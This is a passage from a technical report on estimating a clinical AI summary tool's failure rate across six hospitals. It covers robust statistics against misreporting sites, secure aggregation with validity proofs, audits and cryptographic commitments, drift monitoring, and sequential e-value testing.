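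This evidence can support a suspiciously high rate. A falsely low rate is harder to expose because the hospital has no examples to show, so somebody has to search the summaries it reported as sound for errors. The median is still useful because a large gap between it and the plain average, such as 0.20% against 0.38% here, is a warning sign that someone should investigate before the group publishes either figure.

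### Lies that look like chance

Hospital A would attract attention if it reported no failures. Hospitals B to E together had 10 failures in 5,600 cases. At that rate A should have about 7, and the chance of it having none would be less than one in a thousand. But if A reported 3 failures and hid the other 5, its report would not look strange, because chance would produce 3 or fewer about 7% of the time. Hiding those 5 would lower the pooled rate to 0.19%.

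Qiao and Valiant's theorem describes how much damage this kind of lie can do. They consider a large number of sources, each of which supplies a batch of k cases. A share ε of the sources may be dishonest and can send anything, even after seeing everyone else's data. (This ε has nothing to do with the privacy parameter.) Every honest source has a failure rate within η of the rate the group wants to know. No method can then guarantee an error smaller than the order of

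η + ε / √k

no matter how many sources take part.

The first term arises because all the honest sources might differ from the target in the same direction. The second arises because chance variation in honest reports can hide false ones. Suppose each source has 1,000 cases, a tenth of the sources lie, and the true failure rate is either 49.9% or 50.1%. An honest source would report about 499 or 501 failures on average, but its count has a standard deviation of about 16, so honest reports look almost the same under either rate. The liars can choose their counts to cancel the small difference, so that the full collection of reports has the same distribution under both rates. Adding more sources then measures that distribution more precisely but doesn't help determine which rate is true.

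The theorem is partly reassuring because it shows that grouping cases into batches limits how far liars can shift the estimated rate. If they controlled a tenth of a single pool of cases, they could shift it by up to 10 percentage points. If they control a tenth of the batches and each batch has 1,000 cases, a good method limits the shift to the order of 0.3 points, because batches with larger distortions would stand out from the rest. The same reasoning suggests an even smaller shift for rare failures, since a count with a true rate of 0.24% varies only about a tenth as much as one with a true rate of 50%.

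Qiao and Valiant also give a method that reaches this limit. It counts how many sources reported each possible number of failures, then searches for a narrow range of failure rates that would produce roughly that pattern. Their proof assumes that fewer than 1 source in 900 is dishonest, a threshold they say they could relax only slightly. The number of sources the method needs also grows in proportion to k/ε². For batches of 1,000 cases, that means more than 800 million sources, before multiplying by an unknown constant. The method also becomes very slow when outcomes fall into many categories.

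Jain and Orlitsky (2019), in *Optimal Robust Learning of Discrete Distributions from Batches*, found a much faster method and proved that it works with up to 40% of the batches corrupted. To estimate a failure rate, the method first takes the median of the batches' rates. A batch close to the median gets a suspicion score of zero, and any other batch gets the square of its distance from the median. The method then deletes batches at random, with higher-scoring batches more likely to be deleted, until the total score is low enough. In simulations with up to 49% of the batches corrupted, it did nearly as well as a method that knew which batches were corrupted.

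Neither result guarantees much for six hospitals. One dishonest hospital in six is 17% of the participants, 150 times Qiao and Valiant's limit. Jain and Orlitsky's method tolerates that share but needs many batches. Even with enough batches of 1,000 cases, it guarantees only that the estimated failure rate is within about 35 percentage points of the true rate. A hospital with 400 cases would count as "close to the median" if its rate were within 32 points of it, so the method would not flag F's 1.5% or a false report of zero.

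Real differences between honest hospitals are a further obstacle. If F's true rate is 1.5% and A's is 0.2%, then η is at least 0.65 percentage points, more than twice the pooled rate. Qiao and Valiant mention a possible way forward if the group has a small amount of verified data, which for the hospitals would mean an audit.

### Filtering out false error scores

Joint conformal thresholds, which decide how many answers a tool's prediction sets contain, are also easy to manipulate. In the earlier example of three hospitals with nine cases each, the threshold was an error score of 0.62. If hospital C reported nine zeros instead of its real scores, the threshold would fall to 0.36 and cover only 18 of the 27 real cases, or 67% instead of the intended 80%. If any one hospital reported nine ones, the threshold would rise to 1 and every set would include every possible answer.

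Kang and colleagues designed a filter, Rob-FCP, to remove such reports:

1. Each site divides the range of error scores into bins and sends the share of its scores in each bin.
2. The coordinator measures the distance between every pair of these histograms.
3. It gives each site a suspicion score, which is the average distance to its nearest neighbours. The number of neighbours is one less than the number of sites it believes to be honest.
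4. It drops the most suspicious sites and computes the threshold from the rest.

The tests used five datasets split among simulated sites, with 40% of the sites dishonest and a coverage target of 90%. In one attack, the dishonest sites tried to lower coverage. In another, they tried to make the prediction sets too large to be useful.

| Data | Coverage under the first attack: no filter | Rob-FCP | Answers per set under the second attack: no filter | Rob-FCP |
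|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 80.5% | 89.9% | 10 | 1.8 |
| Everyday objects, 10 types | 82.9% | 89.7% | 10 | 2.4 |
| Everyday objects, 200 types | 82.5% | 90.3% | 200 | 43.7 |
| Sleep recordings | 83.5% | 90.1% | 6 | 1.4 |
| Tissue images | 83.7% | 90.0% | 9 | 1.3 |

A third attack added random noise to the scores. Coverage was between 93.7% and 100% without the filter, and between 90.0% and 92.8% with it. Dishonest sites that copied an honest site's histogram got past the filter but did little damage.

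The filter requires the number of dishonest sites as an input. In a test on the 200 types of object, coverage dropped to 86.8% when the assumed number was much too low. It dropped to 88.0% when the number was too high, because the filter then removed honest sites. Kang and colleagues offer a way to estimate the number, which works best when the false histograms are far from the honest ones. They also assume that most sites are honest and that the coordinator knows each site's true number of cases. A hospital that lies about its number of cases would break the second assumption.

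The Rob-FCP theorem guarantees coverage close to the target, minus penalties for small samples and for differences between honest sites. For six hospitals, one of them dishonest, with 1,000 cases each, the small-sample penalty alone is about 180 percentage points with ten bins and 95% confidence, so the theorem guarantees nothing. Reducing that penalty to 5 points would take about 1.3 million cases per hospital. The evidence that Rob-FCP works in smaller networks therefore comes from the experiments.

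Differences between honest sites can cause problems, as with the three hospitals. Suppose the bins are 0 to 0.3, 0.3 to 0.6, and above 0.6, and the coordinator expects one site to lie.

| Hospital | Lowest bin | Middle bin | Highest bin |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| C | 2 | 3 | 4 |

If all three report honestly, the filter drops C, where the tool makes the largest errors. The threshold falls from 0.62 to 0.39, which covers only 3 of C's 9 cases. If C instead reports nine zeros, its false histogram is closer to A's than B's is, so the filter drops B. The threshold then falls further, to 0.22, which covers only 13 of the 27 real cases. Three hospitals with nine cases each are an extreme example, but a group of six hospitals may also include one that differs from the rest for good reasons.

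### Dishonesty during training

Rob-FCP protects only the threshold. If the sites also train the model together, a dishonest site can damage the model during training. *Communication-Efficient Byzantine-Robust Federated Conformal Prediction via Partial Sharing* (Lari, Arablouei and Werner, 2026) uses a similar filter, but also has each site send only a random part of its model's parameters in each training round. If the sites share 30% of the parameters and a dishonest one adds random noise to its update, on average only 30% of the noise's energy (the sum of its squares) reaches the joint model. Sharing fewer parameters also slows training.

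The models in these tests predict a number, so the result is an interval instead of a set of answers. In a simulation where 20 of 100 sites were dishonest, the unfiltered method had 87.5% coverage when those sites reported low error scores, and 100% coverage when they reported high ones, with intervals more than four times as wide as the new method's. Rob-FCP and the new method both stayed at about 90% coverage, and the new method's intervals were 14% narrower than Rob-FCP's. The gain was about the same for predictions of the temperature at which materials become superconducting. In a test that predicted the release years of songs, where 2 of 10 sites were dishonest, the intervals were 27.6 years wide, compared with 28.9 with full sharing. That difference is much smaller than the variation between runs.

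The advantage also depends on the attack. When dishonest sites kept their updates within the normal range of honest ones, the new method's intervals were up to 17% wider than Rob-FCP's. Existing defences did far better against plain noise. Merging the models with a median during training gave intervals 0.44 wide, compared with 1.62 for the new method. So Lari and colleagues describe partial sharing as a complement to such defences, and its clearest benefit is that sites send less data. Only the filter would be useful to hospitals that buy a finished tool.

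### Noise that helps a liar

Adding noise to each record to protect privacy can make lying more effective. Cheu, Smith and Ullman (2019), in *Manipulation Attacks in Local Differential Privacy*, explain that each noisy message then contains very little information about the real data, so the coordinator has to magnify small differences between messages. This also magnifies the effect of false messages.

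With randomised response at a privacy parameter of ε = 1, each summary's verdict has a 27% chance of being flipped, and the coordinator corrects for this by dividing by 0.46. Each label that a liar changes from "sound" to "failure" therefore adds about 2.2 failures to the estimate, compared with 20 at ε = 0.1.

If Hospital A reported honestly, it would send about 1,080 "failure" labels for its 4,000 summaries, give or take about 28 by chance. If it removed 28 of them, nobody would notice, but the estimated number of failures across the six hospitals would fall by 61, which is more than the true total of 24. Without the noise, A could hide at most its own 8 failures.

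Cheu and colleagues prove that this problem affects every method in which participants add their own noise and report once, not just randomised response. If m of n participants are dishonest, they can shift the result by an amount on the order of m/(εn), compared with m/n if they could lie only about their data. The damage grows roughly with the square root of the number of possible answers. Ignoring constants, a dishonest share of around 1% could make the result useless if participants sorted errors into 100 types at ε = 0.1.

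The theorem matters most for data from millions of phones. If each hospital instead adds a little noise to its total and the coordinator adds up the totals, a false count has no more influence than it would without noise. Cheu and colleagues favour cryptographic methods that give the accuracy of a trusted coordinator without requiring one. Secure aggregation can do this for the six hospitals, but it also hides each hospital's rate, so the coordinator can no longer take a median or compare histograms. A false count would enter the total undetected unless each hospital also had to prove that its hidden number followed the rules.

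## Checking reports without seeing the records

When secure aggregation hides each hospital's count, a dishonest hospital can cancel out other hospitals' failures as well as leave out its own. The five hospitals other than A have 16 failures between them, so if A reports −16, the total is zero and nobody can see that A's count was negative. Cryptography can rule out impossible counts like this one, but to catch a count that is possible but false, someone has to look at the records or at evidence from outside the hospital.

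### Two servers and a proof

Prio, a system that Henry Corrigan-Gibbs and Dan Boneh published in 2017, uses two servers run by different organisations. Each site splits its report into two random-looking shares and sends one to each server. Neither server can read a report without the other's share. Each server adds up the shares it receives, and the two sums together give the total. *Samplable Anonymous Aggregation for Private Federated Data Analysis* (Talwar, Jina and colleagues, 2024) describes an Apple design that builds on Prio. It points out that each participant sends only one message, which avoids the problems that dropouts cause in methods with several rounds, such as pairwise masking.

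Splitting the report does not stop A from sending −16. *Verifiable Distributed Aggregation Functions* (Barnes, Cook and colleagues, 2026) explains that shares of an invalid number look exactly like shares of a valid one. Prio therefore requires each site to attach a validity proof, which the two servers check together.

Suppose hospital F reports 6 failures, and everyone knows that it reviewed 400 cases. The servers need to check that the hidden count is between 0 and 400. In the version that Barnes and colleagues specify, F writes its count as a list of nine entries, each 0 or 1, with these weights:

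1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64, 128, 145

F puts a 1 at the weights 2 and 4 and a 0 everywhere else. The weights add up to 400, so no list of zeros and ones can stand for a negative number or for more than 400. With ordinary binary weights, the last would be 256 and the list could reach 511. The servers only have to check that every entry x is 0 or 1, which is true exactly when x² − x = 0.

F then splits each entry into shares. Working modulo 1,009, it might split a 1 into 612 and 398, which add up to 1,010 and leave a remainder of 1. A server that receives only the 612 cannot determine whether the entry is 0, 1 or 700.

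Each server can add its shares and multiply them by known weights on its own. It cannot square x, because the square of a sum contains the product of the two shares, and neither server has both. F has to do the squaring and prove that it did so correctly. For a single entry x = 1, leaving out the modulus, the proof works like this:

1. F picks a random number, say 4, and takes the straight line L(t) that equals 4 at t = 0 and x at t = 1. Here L(t) = 4 − 3t.
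2. F works out Q(t) = L(t)² − L(t) = 9t² − 21t + 12 and sends each server shares of the random number and of the three coefficients.
3. The servers combine their shares of Q(1), which should equal x² − x. They get 9 − 21 + 12 = 0, as required.
4. The servers pick a value of t that F could not predict, say 10, and combine their shares of L(10) and Q(10). They get −26 and 702. Since (−26)² + 26 = 702, F computed Q correctly.

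If F had entered x = 5, the true value of Q(1) would be 20. To pass step 3, F would have to send a false Q, and two different quadratics agree at no more than two values of t. The real system works modulo a prime close to 2⁶⁴, so a false Q would pass step 4 about once in 10¹⁹ attempts. The servers learn nothing about x from −26 and 702, because both depend on F's random number. A real proof covers all nine entries at once.

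If the number of cases is also secret, a site can report its failures and its sound cases as two separate counts, each with a proof that it is neither negative nor implausibly large. The total number of cases is the sum of the two counts, so the failures cannot exceed it.

### Where the standards stand

Barnes and colleagues' document specifies the cryptography, known as VDAF. *Distributed Aggregation Protocol for Privacy Preserving Measurement* (Geoghegan, Patton and colleagues, 2026) specifies DAP, the protocol for the messages that sites and servers exchange. One server, the Leader, receives both shares and passes the second to the other server, the Helper. The site encrypts the Helper's share so that the Leader cannot read or change it. The servers also reject duplicate reports and release each batch only once, so that nobody can isolate a late report by subtracting one release from another.

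Both documents were still drafts in late 2026. VDAF reached its 22nd draft on 14 August and has the consensus of the internet research group on cryptography, which intends it as an informational document rather than a formal standard. DAP is meant to become a standard and reached its 20th draft in October. Its working group had planned to submit it for approval by December 2023. The group has agreed on the content, but the document still needs revisions and a write-up, and is held up by another document that it refers to. Anyone who builds on the drafts should expect changes. For example, draft 18 of VDAF introduced the weights in the example above, which halved the length of the list but made the software incompatible with earlier versions.

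DAP also requires many participants for reasonable privacy, so it would protect six hospitals less well. The hospitals would also need two operators they trust not to collude, perhaps a university and a hospital association.

*Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo, 2025) avoids the second server. Each participant encrypts its numbers so that the server can add up the encrypted reports and decrypt only their sum. To decrypt it, the server needs the sum of the participants' keys, which it gets from a committee of participants who hold shares of those keys. Participants prove that their numbers lie in the permitted range and that they followed the protocol. The server drops anyone whose proof fails and continues with the rest.

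Armadillo takes three rounds of messages. In simulations with 1,000 participants, a sum took 37 to 55 seconds, compared with at least 203 to 341 seconds for the closest earlier system, which needed 9 to 13 rounds. Most of that time was spent waiting for slow participants. Each participant spent 1.1 to 15 seconds computing and sent 166 to 660 kilobytes, depending on whether it reported about 1,000 numbers or 16,000. A hospital could easily handle that, but the committee in these tests had 512 members. With the same security settings, it would need more than 255 even if nobody cheated or dropped out. Armadillo therefore suits a national network or a population of phones better than six hospitals. The privacy guarantee also assumes that the server follows the protocol.

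### A false zero is a valid number

A could hide its 8 failures by reporting 0 out of 4,000. Zero is in the permitted range, so A could produce a valid proof for it. A could also produce a valid proof for 4,000 failures. A lower maximum would limit exaggeration, but it would also prevent an honest site with a very bad tool from reporting its real count.

Geoghegan and colleagues separate "validity" from "correctness" for this reason. A person who spent 30 seconds on a task can report 60, and DAP is not designed to detect the false report. Ma and colleagues likewise promise only that dishonest participants can do no more than misreport within the permitted range. Such misreporting is most of the problem for failure rates, since the lies that would change the dispute with the vendor are all believable numbers.

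### Re-reading a random sample

The most direct check is to send an independent reviewer to the hospital to re-read some of the summaries that the hospital reported as sound. The records stay on site, and the reviewer tells the coordinator only how many of them were wrong.

Suppose the reviewer draws n of A's 4,000 cases at random. Each of the 8 hidden failures escapes the draw with probability 1 − n/4,000, so the chance that all of them escape is approximately

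(1 − n/4,000)⁸

For 200 cases this is 0.95⁸ = 0.66, so the audit finds at least one hidden failure about a third of the time. To find one with 95% certainty, the reviewer needs the expression to equal 0.05, which gives

n = 4,000 × (1 − 0.05^(1/8)) ≈ 1,250

Reviewing that many cases at five minutes each would take more than 100 hours, compared with 17 hours for 200 cases. If the reviewer recognises only 80% of the errors, the number of cases needed rises to about 1,560.

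Targeted sampling costs much less when something predicts where the failures are. The table assumes again that the reviewer recognises every error.

| Cases the reviewer reads | Number | Chance of finding a hidden failure |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 200 | 34% |
| Random | 1,250 | 95% |
| Random cases from the 400 longest records, which contain 6 of the 8 failures | 157 | 95% |
| Every case flagged by an AI judge that catches 90% of errors and wrongly flags 5% of sound summaries | About 207 | Almost 100% |

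The judge in the last row would save little work in estimating a rare failure rate, but it is much more useful for an audit, where the reviewer needs to find only one real failure among the records the judge flags. However, if A knows that auditors concentrate on long records, it can report the failures in those and hide the ones in short records, so part of every audit should select records at random.

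One missed failure doesn't prove that A lied. If A's reviewers honestly catch 80% of errors and found 8, they probably missed about 2 more, and a random audit of 200 cases would turn up at least one of those about 10% of the time. The coordinator should compare the number of missed failures with the number expected from the hospital's known detection rate. The evidence against A would be far stronger if its own reviewers had marked the summary as faulty and A had then reported it as sound.

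### Planted cases

The coordinator can also add summaries with known errors to the reviewers' queue. This resembles the 200-case test set that measures each site's detection rate, except that the hospital does not know which cases are tests. A dishonest hospital would do its best on a test it recognised, then go back to hiding failures.

Suppose an auditor plants ten faulty summaries at A. Honest reviewers with an 80% detection rate would report about eight of them. If A secretly discards half of the failures its reviewers find, it will report about four. An honest hospital would report four or fewer less than 1% of the time. Planted cases also expose reviewers who approve everything without reading it. Ten cases are enough to detect large-scale hiding even if real failures are very rare, because the auditor chooses how many to plant.

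A hospital can evade this check if it can spot the planted cases, for example because the patient does not exist in its records system. The auditor should therefore alter copies of real summaries, perhaps by deleting a severe allergy. The altered copies must go only to the reviewers and never into a patient's record, and the coordinator must subtract them from the hospital's count.

### Logs that nobody can change later

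A hospital that finds a serious error might claim that the case was never in its sample, or replace the faulty summary with a corrected one before the auditor arrives. It cannot do either unnoticed if it has already made a cryptographic commitment to its log. *Private, Outsourced Client Input Validation for Web Services Using Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Tabassum and Asghar, 2026) explains that nobody can work out the contents from such a commitment, and that the person who made it cannot later open it to show different contents.

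The hospital puts its log and a random number through a hash function, which produces a short code that would change if anyone altered a single character. The random number prevents outsiders from checking guesses about the log's contents against the code. The hospital sends the code to the coordinator and keeps the log.

A would have to commit to the full text of all 20,000 summaries it produced in the quarter before the coordinator drew the 4,000 for review, and to its reviewers' verdicts before the coordinator drew the cases to re-read. If A arranges its codes in a tree, it can prove that a particular summary was in the log by showing about 15 other codes, without revealing the rest of the log.

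A commitment cannot reveal what a hospital left out before making it. Daily commitments would give the hospital less time to leave things out than quarterly ones. The hospital could also pressure its reviewers to give false verdicts, which only re-reading or planted cases would detect.

### Comparison with outside records

The vendor's usage count exposes cases missing from the log as well as invented ones. If the vendor's servers produced 20,000 summaries for A and the log contains 19,400, A has to explain the other 600. The count cannot show whether any summary was wrong, and the vendor might adjust it to help the hospital. Records from other sources can point to hidden failures directly. For example, if a pharmacy blocked a prescription because of an allergy that was missing from the summary, the auditor can check how A's reviewers judged that summary.

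Tabassum and Asghar's protocol might let the coordinator match individual cases without seeing them. A third party checks that a user's hidden entry has the right format and appears in a private database, such as a list of registered patients, without learning the entry or the database's contents. Creating a proof took less than 2 seconds and checking it slightly more, while the initial setup took 41 seconds for a database of 1,000 entries and 25 minutes for 10,000. A hospital could use this to prove to the coordinator that each case number it reports is on the vendor's list. Creating the proofs for 4,000 cases would take about two hours, and the coordinator would still need a way to stop the hospital from using a number twice. The protocol also assumes that the user and the third party do not collude. For six hospitals, comparing totals is probably enough.

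### Making honesty worthwhile

An audit can deter lying without being certain to catch it. Suppose A gains a certain sum by hiding its failures, but only if the audit misses them. With a 34% chance of detection, A loses on average by hiding them once the penalty exceeds about twice that sum (0.66/0.34). If A hides 8 failures every quarter, four such audits have an 81% chance of catching it at least once. The penalty might be expulsion from the group or repayment of a vendor's discount. It should apply only to false reports, because penalizing high failure rates would give hospitals another reason to lie.

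Confidentiality gives institutions less reason to misreport failures. For example, a hospital that fears lawsuits can report through a Patient Safety Organization. US federal law generally keeps analyses prepared for such organisations out of malpractice cases, though it does not protect the original patient records.

A group can also share its detailed results only with members that contribute. This rewards taking part, but a hospital could get access by falsely reporting zero failures, so access should also depend on passing the audits. Warnings about serious failures should go to every hospital that uses the tool, because patients had no say in whether their hospital joined.

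Networks that train a model together sometimes score each site's contribution and divide rewards accordingly. The Shapley value, a common reference for these scores, averages how much a site adds to every possible combination of the others. Calculating it requires access to the models for all those combinations, which secure aggregation prevents. Each site can see only the starting model, the joint model and its own update.

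Jaramillo Velez, Biczok and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Leave-One-Out*, compare three scores that work within this limit:

- **Leave-One-Out** is the drop in the joint model's performance when a site removes its own update.
- **Fair-Private** averages that drop with the improvement when the site adds its update to the starting model, then scales the scores so that they add up to the joint model's performance.
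- **Everybody-Else** infers a site's contribution from measurements by the other sites. If the other sites' own updates achieve little by themselves, the site gets more of the credit.

With the first two, each site calculates its own score and can simply exaggerate it. With Everybody-Else it cannot raise its score directly.

The researchers tested the scores on three sets of medical images and one of everyday objects, divided among nine simulated sites. They measured how closely each method's ranking of the sites matched the ranking from an approximate Shapley value, with 1 being a perfect match. The result was 0.55 to 0.82 for Leave-One-Out and 0.89 to 0.95 for the two new scores. With 15 sites, the new scores' results fell to between 0.84 and 0.87. In another test, where one site trained on deliberately wrong labels, both new scores ranked that site last more often than Leave-One-Out did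 and nearly as often as the approximate Shapley value, though there were only ten runs.

Everybody-Else also has weaknesses. A site can report falsely low measurements to reduce the others' scores. In a test with six sites, a single site accounted for 27% to 31% of every other site's score. Jaramillo Velez and colleagues suggest replacing the sum with a median, but that would bring back the problems that medians have when honest sites differ. The score also rewards free riders. In one of their examples with three sites, a site that adds nothing to any combination gets a quarter of the credit. The method also assumes that sites do not collude and that they train honestly, even if they lie about the scores.

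These scores measure how much a site improves a model, and a failure count does not improve a model. Applying the same idea to the six hospitals could do harm. If the group rewarded reports that agree with the others, F would get the least, although its 6 failures are the group's most useful finding. It would be safer to pay hospitals the same amount for every reviewed case that passes an audit, whether or not the case contains an error.

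## Repeating the estimate as the system and its use change

The six hospitals' rate of 0.24% applies to version 4.2 of the summary tool between January and March. Even if the hospitals reported every count honestly, the rate may be wrong by autumn, because the tool, the patients or the staff will have changed.

Vendors update their models, and smaller changes can also affect failure rates. *Metrological and Algorithmic Traceability of Machine Learning in Laboratory Medicine* recommends locking the version for each clinical release and rechecking any performance claim after retraining, a new threshold or a change in how the software reads its inputs. The cases also change. Dolin and colleagues distinguish a new mix of patients, a change in how common the outcome is (as in a flu season), and a change in what the same inputs mean, for example after new treatment guidelines. A school's essay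 detector may wrongly flag more pupils after an intake with more second-language writers. *Considering the missing science of retraining and maintenance in medical artificial intelligence* also points to new coding and documentation habits, which matter for any tool that reads patient records.

Staff adapt as well. Clinicians who learn that the tool omits allergies may check for them by habit, so fewer errors survive editing even though the tool is no better. They can also grow less careful. At the NHS trust where staff accepted more of the X-ray tools' findings over time, the acceptance rate rose from about 70% to 83% over ten sessions, according to the model fitted by Luis and colleagues. But there were only four readers, and the tools may have deserved the extra trust.

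How often tools get worse is uncertain. *High Time for Pathology AI* cites a study that found deterioration in 91% of 128 combinations of model and dataset, but warns against reading this as the share of pathology tools that will deteriorate. The monitor in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) is designed to ignore harmless changes. It compares a model's answers on new cases with those of slightly varied copies of the model, and raises an alarm if they disagree more than they did on familiar data. It works without confirmed outcomes but requires access to the model's inner layers, which a hospital that buys a finished tool rarely has.

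### When old counts still apply

After an update, the hospitals can keep using their old counts if the change cannot affect the failures they count. They can keep them after a change to the login screen, for example, but need a new count after a change of underlying language model. For updates in between, they can run both versions on a few thousand stored records and have reviewers read only the summaries that differ in substance.

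If the versions are similar but not equivalent, the group can discount the old counts by a weight w between 0 and 1:

rate = (new failures + w × old failures) / (new cases + w × old cases)

Statisticians call this a power prior. Suppose version 4.3 has 3 failures in its first 1,000 cases, and the group still has the older data, with 24 failures in 10,000 cases.

| Weight on old counts | Old cases that count | Estimate | Average estimate if the new version's true rate is 0.6% |
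|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 0.25% | 0.27% |
| 0.2 | 2,000 | 0.26% | 0.36% |
| 0 | 0 | 0.30% | 0.60% |

Old counts make the estimate more stable, but they also hide a deterioration, as the last column shows. So w should be small unless the group has good evidence that the versions behave alike. The group has to choose w before it sees the new results. It can also give older counts less weight, for instance by halving the weight of all existing counts every quarter.

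### Why monthly tests raise false alarms

Suppose the hospitals decide that a serious-error rate of up to 0.2% is tolerable, and test each month's new cases at the 5% level. If the true rate is exactly 0.2% and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. If each hospital runs its own test, there are 72 tests a year and the chance rises to 98%.

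Retesting all the accumulated cases each month gives fewer false alarms, because the tests overlap, but the number still grows. Ter Schure, Amstutz and colleagues (2026) explain in *ALL-IN meta-analysis for flexibility and validity in prospective and retrospective evidence synthesis* that, with enough updates, an ordinary 95% interval is certain to miss the true value at some point. Luis and colleagues ran a separate chart for each X-ray finding, vendor and direction of change, each with a false-alarm chance of about 5%. They got four signals and acknowledge that some may be due to chance, because they did not correct for the number of charts.

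A Bonferroni correction would work if the group knew in advance how many tests it would run. Monitoring has no planned end, so the group needs a different measure of evidence.

### E-values

*E-values* (Vovk and Wang, 2019) defines an e-value as a number that is never negative and whose expected value is at most 1 if the hypothesis under test is true. It works like the payout from a €1 bet against the hypothesis. If the hypothesis is true, the bet makes no money on average, so the chance of ending up with €20 or more is at most 1 in 20.

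To test "the rate is at most 0.2%", the hospitals can bet on a rate of 0.4%. Each reviewed case multiplies their money by its probability under 0.4% divided by its probability under 0.2%:

- a failure multiplies it by 0.004 / 0.002 = 2
- a sound summary multiplies it by 0.996 / 0.998, or about 0.998

If the true rate is 0.2%, the average multiplier is 0.002 × 2 + 0.998 × (0.996 / 0.998) = 1. If the true rate is lower, failures are rarer and the average is below 1. The condition therefore holds for every rate up to 0.2%. For y failures in n independent cases,

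E = 2^y × (0.996 / 0.998)^(n − y)

| Hospital | Failures / cases | E-value |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8 / 4,000 | 0.09 |
| B | 5 / 2,500 | 0.21 |
| C | 3 / 1,500 | 0.40 |
| D | 2 / 1,000 | 0.54 |
| E | 0 / 600 | 0.30 |
| F | 6 / 400 | 29 |
| Product of all six | 24 / 10,000 | 0.03 |
| Average of all six | | 5.1 |

The product and the average of the e-values both test the hypothesis that no hospital has a rate above 0.2%, but against different alternatives. The product tests it against a rate of 0.4% at all six hospitals. Because A to E have rates of 0.2% or less, their e-values multiply to about 0.001, and F's e-value of 29 is too small to make up for that. The average gives each hospital a weight of one sixth, so one bad hospital can make it large. The product would be the better choice after an update that made the tool worse everywhere, but it requires independent e-values. Vovk and Wang prove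 that an average is valid even if the e-values depend on each other.

The group could validly report F's e-value of 29 as its result only if it had chosen F before the count. The largest of six e-values is not an e-value, because its expected value can be as high as 6. Dividing it by 6 corrects for the choice and gives 4.8, close to the average. The group may weight the hospitals unequally if, as in *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024), it fixes the weights in advance. With half the weight on F, the result would have been 14.7.

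An average of 5.1 is below 20, so it raises no alarm, even though a hospital with a rate of 0.2% would find 6 or more failures in 400 cases only about once in 5,000 tries. The bet was poorly matched to F, where a bet on a rate of 1.5% would have turned €1 into about €1,000. If the group had split its stake equally between 0.4% and 1.5% beforehand, the average over the six hospitals would have been about 87.

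### Adding evidence over time

Evidence from new cases multiplies the earlier evidence, as if the hospitals were reinvesting their winnings. The false-alarm limit then covers all future tests, not just one. Suppose the hypothesis is true and the group plans to stop as soon as its money reaches €20. A fair game stays fair under any stopping rule, so the average amount at the end is still at most €1. If the chance of reaching €20 were more than 1 in 20, the average would exceed €1. By this result, called Ville's inequality, the chance of ever raising a false alarm at €20 is at most 5%, however often the coordinator looks.

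*ALL-IN meta-analysis* (ter Schure and Grünwald, 2021) applied this to vaccine trials, betting on 50% effectiveness against a hypothesis of at most 30%. A €1 bet would have grown to about €118 million in the Pfizer/BioNTech trial but only €1.84 in the CureVac trial, though the bet could have continued from that amount in a later trial. In 1,000 simulations of a vaccine with 30% effectiveness, 1.1% of the bets ever passed a threshold meant to let through at most 2.5%, so the guarantee is somewhat cautious.

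Each hospital needs to send the coordinator only its running e-value, and secure aggregation can add these up without showing which is whose. Averaging the running e-values is better at finding a problem that persists at one hospital than averaging the hospitals' e-values each quarter and multiplying those averages. Suppose F finds 4 failures in another 400 cases next quarter, while the other hospitals repeat their earlier results. F's running e-value rises to 210, and the average of the six running e-values is 35, which triggers the alarm. Multiplying the quarterly averages would give only 7.4.

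Sharing the work also speeds up detection. If an update raised the rate to 0.4% everywhere, the product would need about 4,000 cases on average to reach 20. The six hospitals review that many in about five weeks, while E alone would need more than a year and a half. But if the rate rose only to 0.25%, the product would tend to shrink, because with this bet it grows in the long run only when the true rate is above about 0.29%.

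An interval that stays valid however often it is updated must be wider than an ordinary one, by ter Schure, Amstutz and colleagues' estimate about three standard errors on each side instead of two. For the six hospitals' pooled rate, that gives roughly 0.13% to 0.44%, which is still above the vendor's promised 0.1%. The method let a group of trials of the BCG vaccine against COVID-19 conclude by the end of 2020 that the vaccine had no relevant benefit, before any single trial had finished. For a one-off estimate with a fixed sample, ter Schure and colleagues consider the extra width a waste. *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2026) also found that the loss of power compared with conventional planned looks depends on how often analysts look, and becomes a gain under continuous monitoring.

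### Restarting after a quiet period

A long good record can delay an alarm. After a year of 40,000 cases at a failure rate of 0.2%, the product would typically have fallen to about 2 in 100 billion. If the rate then doubled, the product would first have to recover from that low value, and the alarm would take about eleven months instead of five weeks.

The remedy is to place a new €1 bet every month, keep the old ones running, and add up their values. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) gives the guarantees for such sums. If the alarm sounds when the total reaches €A, the average time to a false alarm is at least A months, and the chance of one in the first m months is at most m/A. With a threshold of €20, the chance of a false alarm within a year could therefore be as high as 60%. *A complete characterization of sequential testability and change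 detectability in i.i.d. models* (2026) makes the same point, that a guarantee about the average alone permits many early false alarms. A threshold of €240 lowers the one-year limit to 5%, and the group would detect a doubled rate after about nine weeks.

Lenders have the same problem with credit scores. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) uses monthly e-values with restarts to check whether a deployed model still spreads its risk estimates correctly across loans.

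After an update that could affect the results, the group should reset the e-value to 1, because the old cases are evidence about the old version. The old counts can still help the group choose which rate to bet on, as long as it chooses before the new cases arrive.

### Private e-values

Sending an e-value instead of a count does not hide the count, because anyone who knows that F reviewed 400 cases can work out from its e-value of 29 that it found 6 failures. Adding ordinary noise would break the statistical guarantee. If the coordinator added zero-mean noise to the logarithm of an e-value, the expected e-value would rise, because doubling a number adds more than halving it subtracts.

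Csillag and Mesquita (2025), in *Differentially Private E-Values*, solved this with noise that leans downward:

private e-value = E × e^(−ξ)

Here ξ is a random number from a bell curve whose mean is half its variance, which makes the expected value of e^(−ξ) exactly 1. *Gaussian Differentially Private e-values* (Kuang, Gang and Xia, 2026) uses a standard deviation of Δ/μ, where Δ is the most one patient can change ln E and μ is a privacy parameter similar to ε. Changing one verdict from sound to failure multiplies E by about 2, so Δ is about 0.7. At μ = 1, someone trying to tell which of two equally likely verdicts a patient's summary received would be right at most 69% of the time.

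With μ = 1, F's 29 would typically become about 23, and 95% of the time it would be between 6 and 89. With μ = 0.25, it would typically become 0.6, which would leave no evidence.

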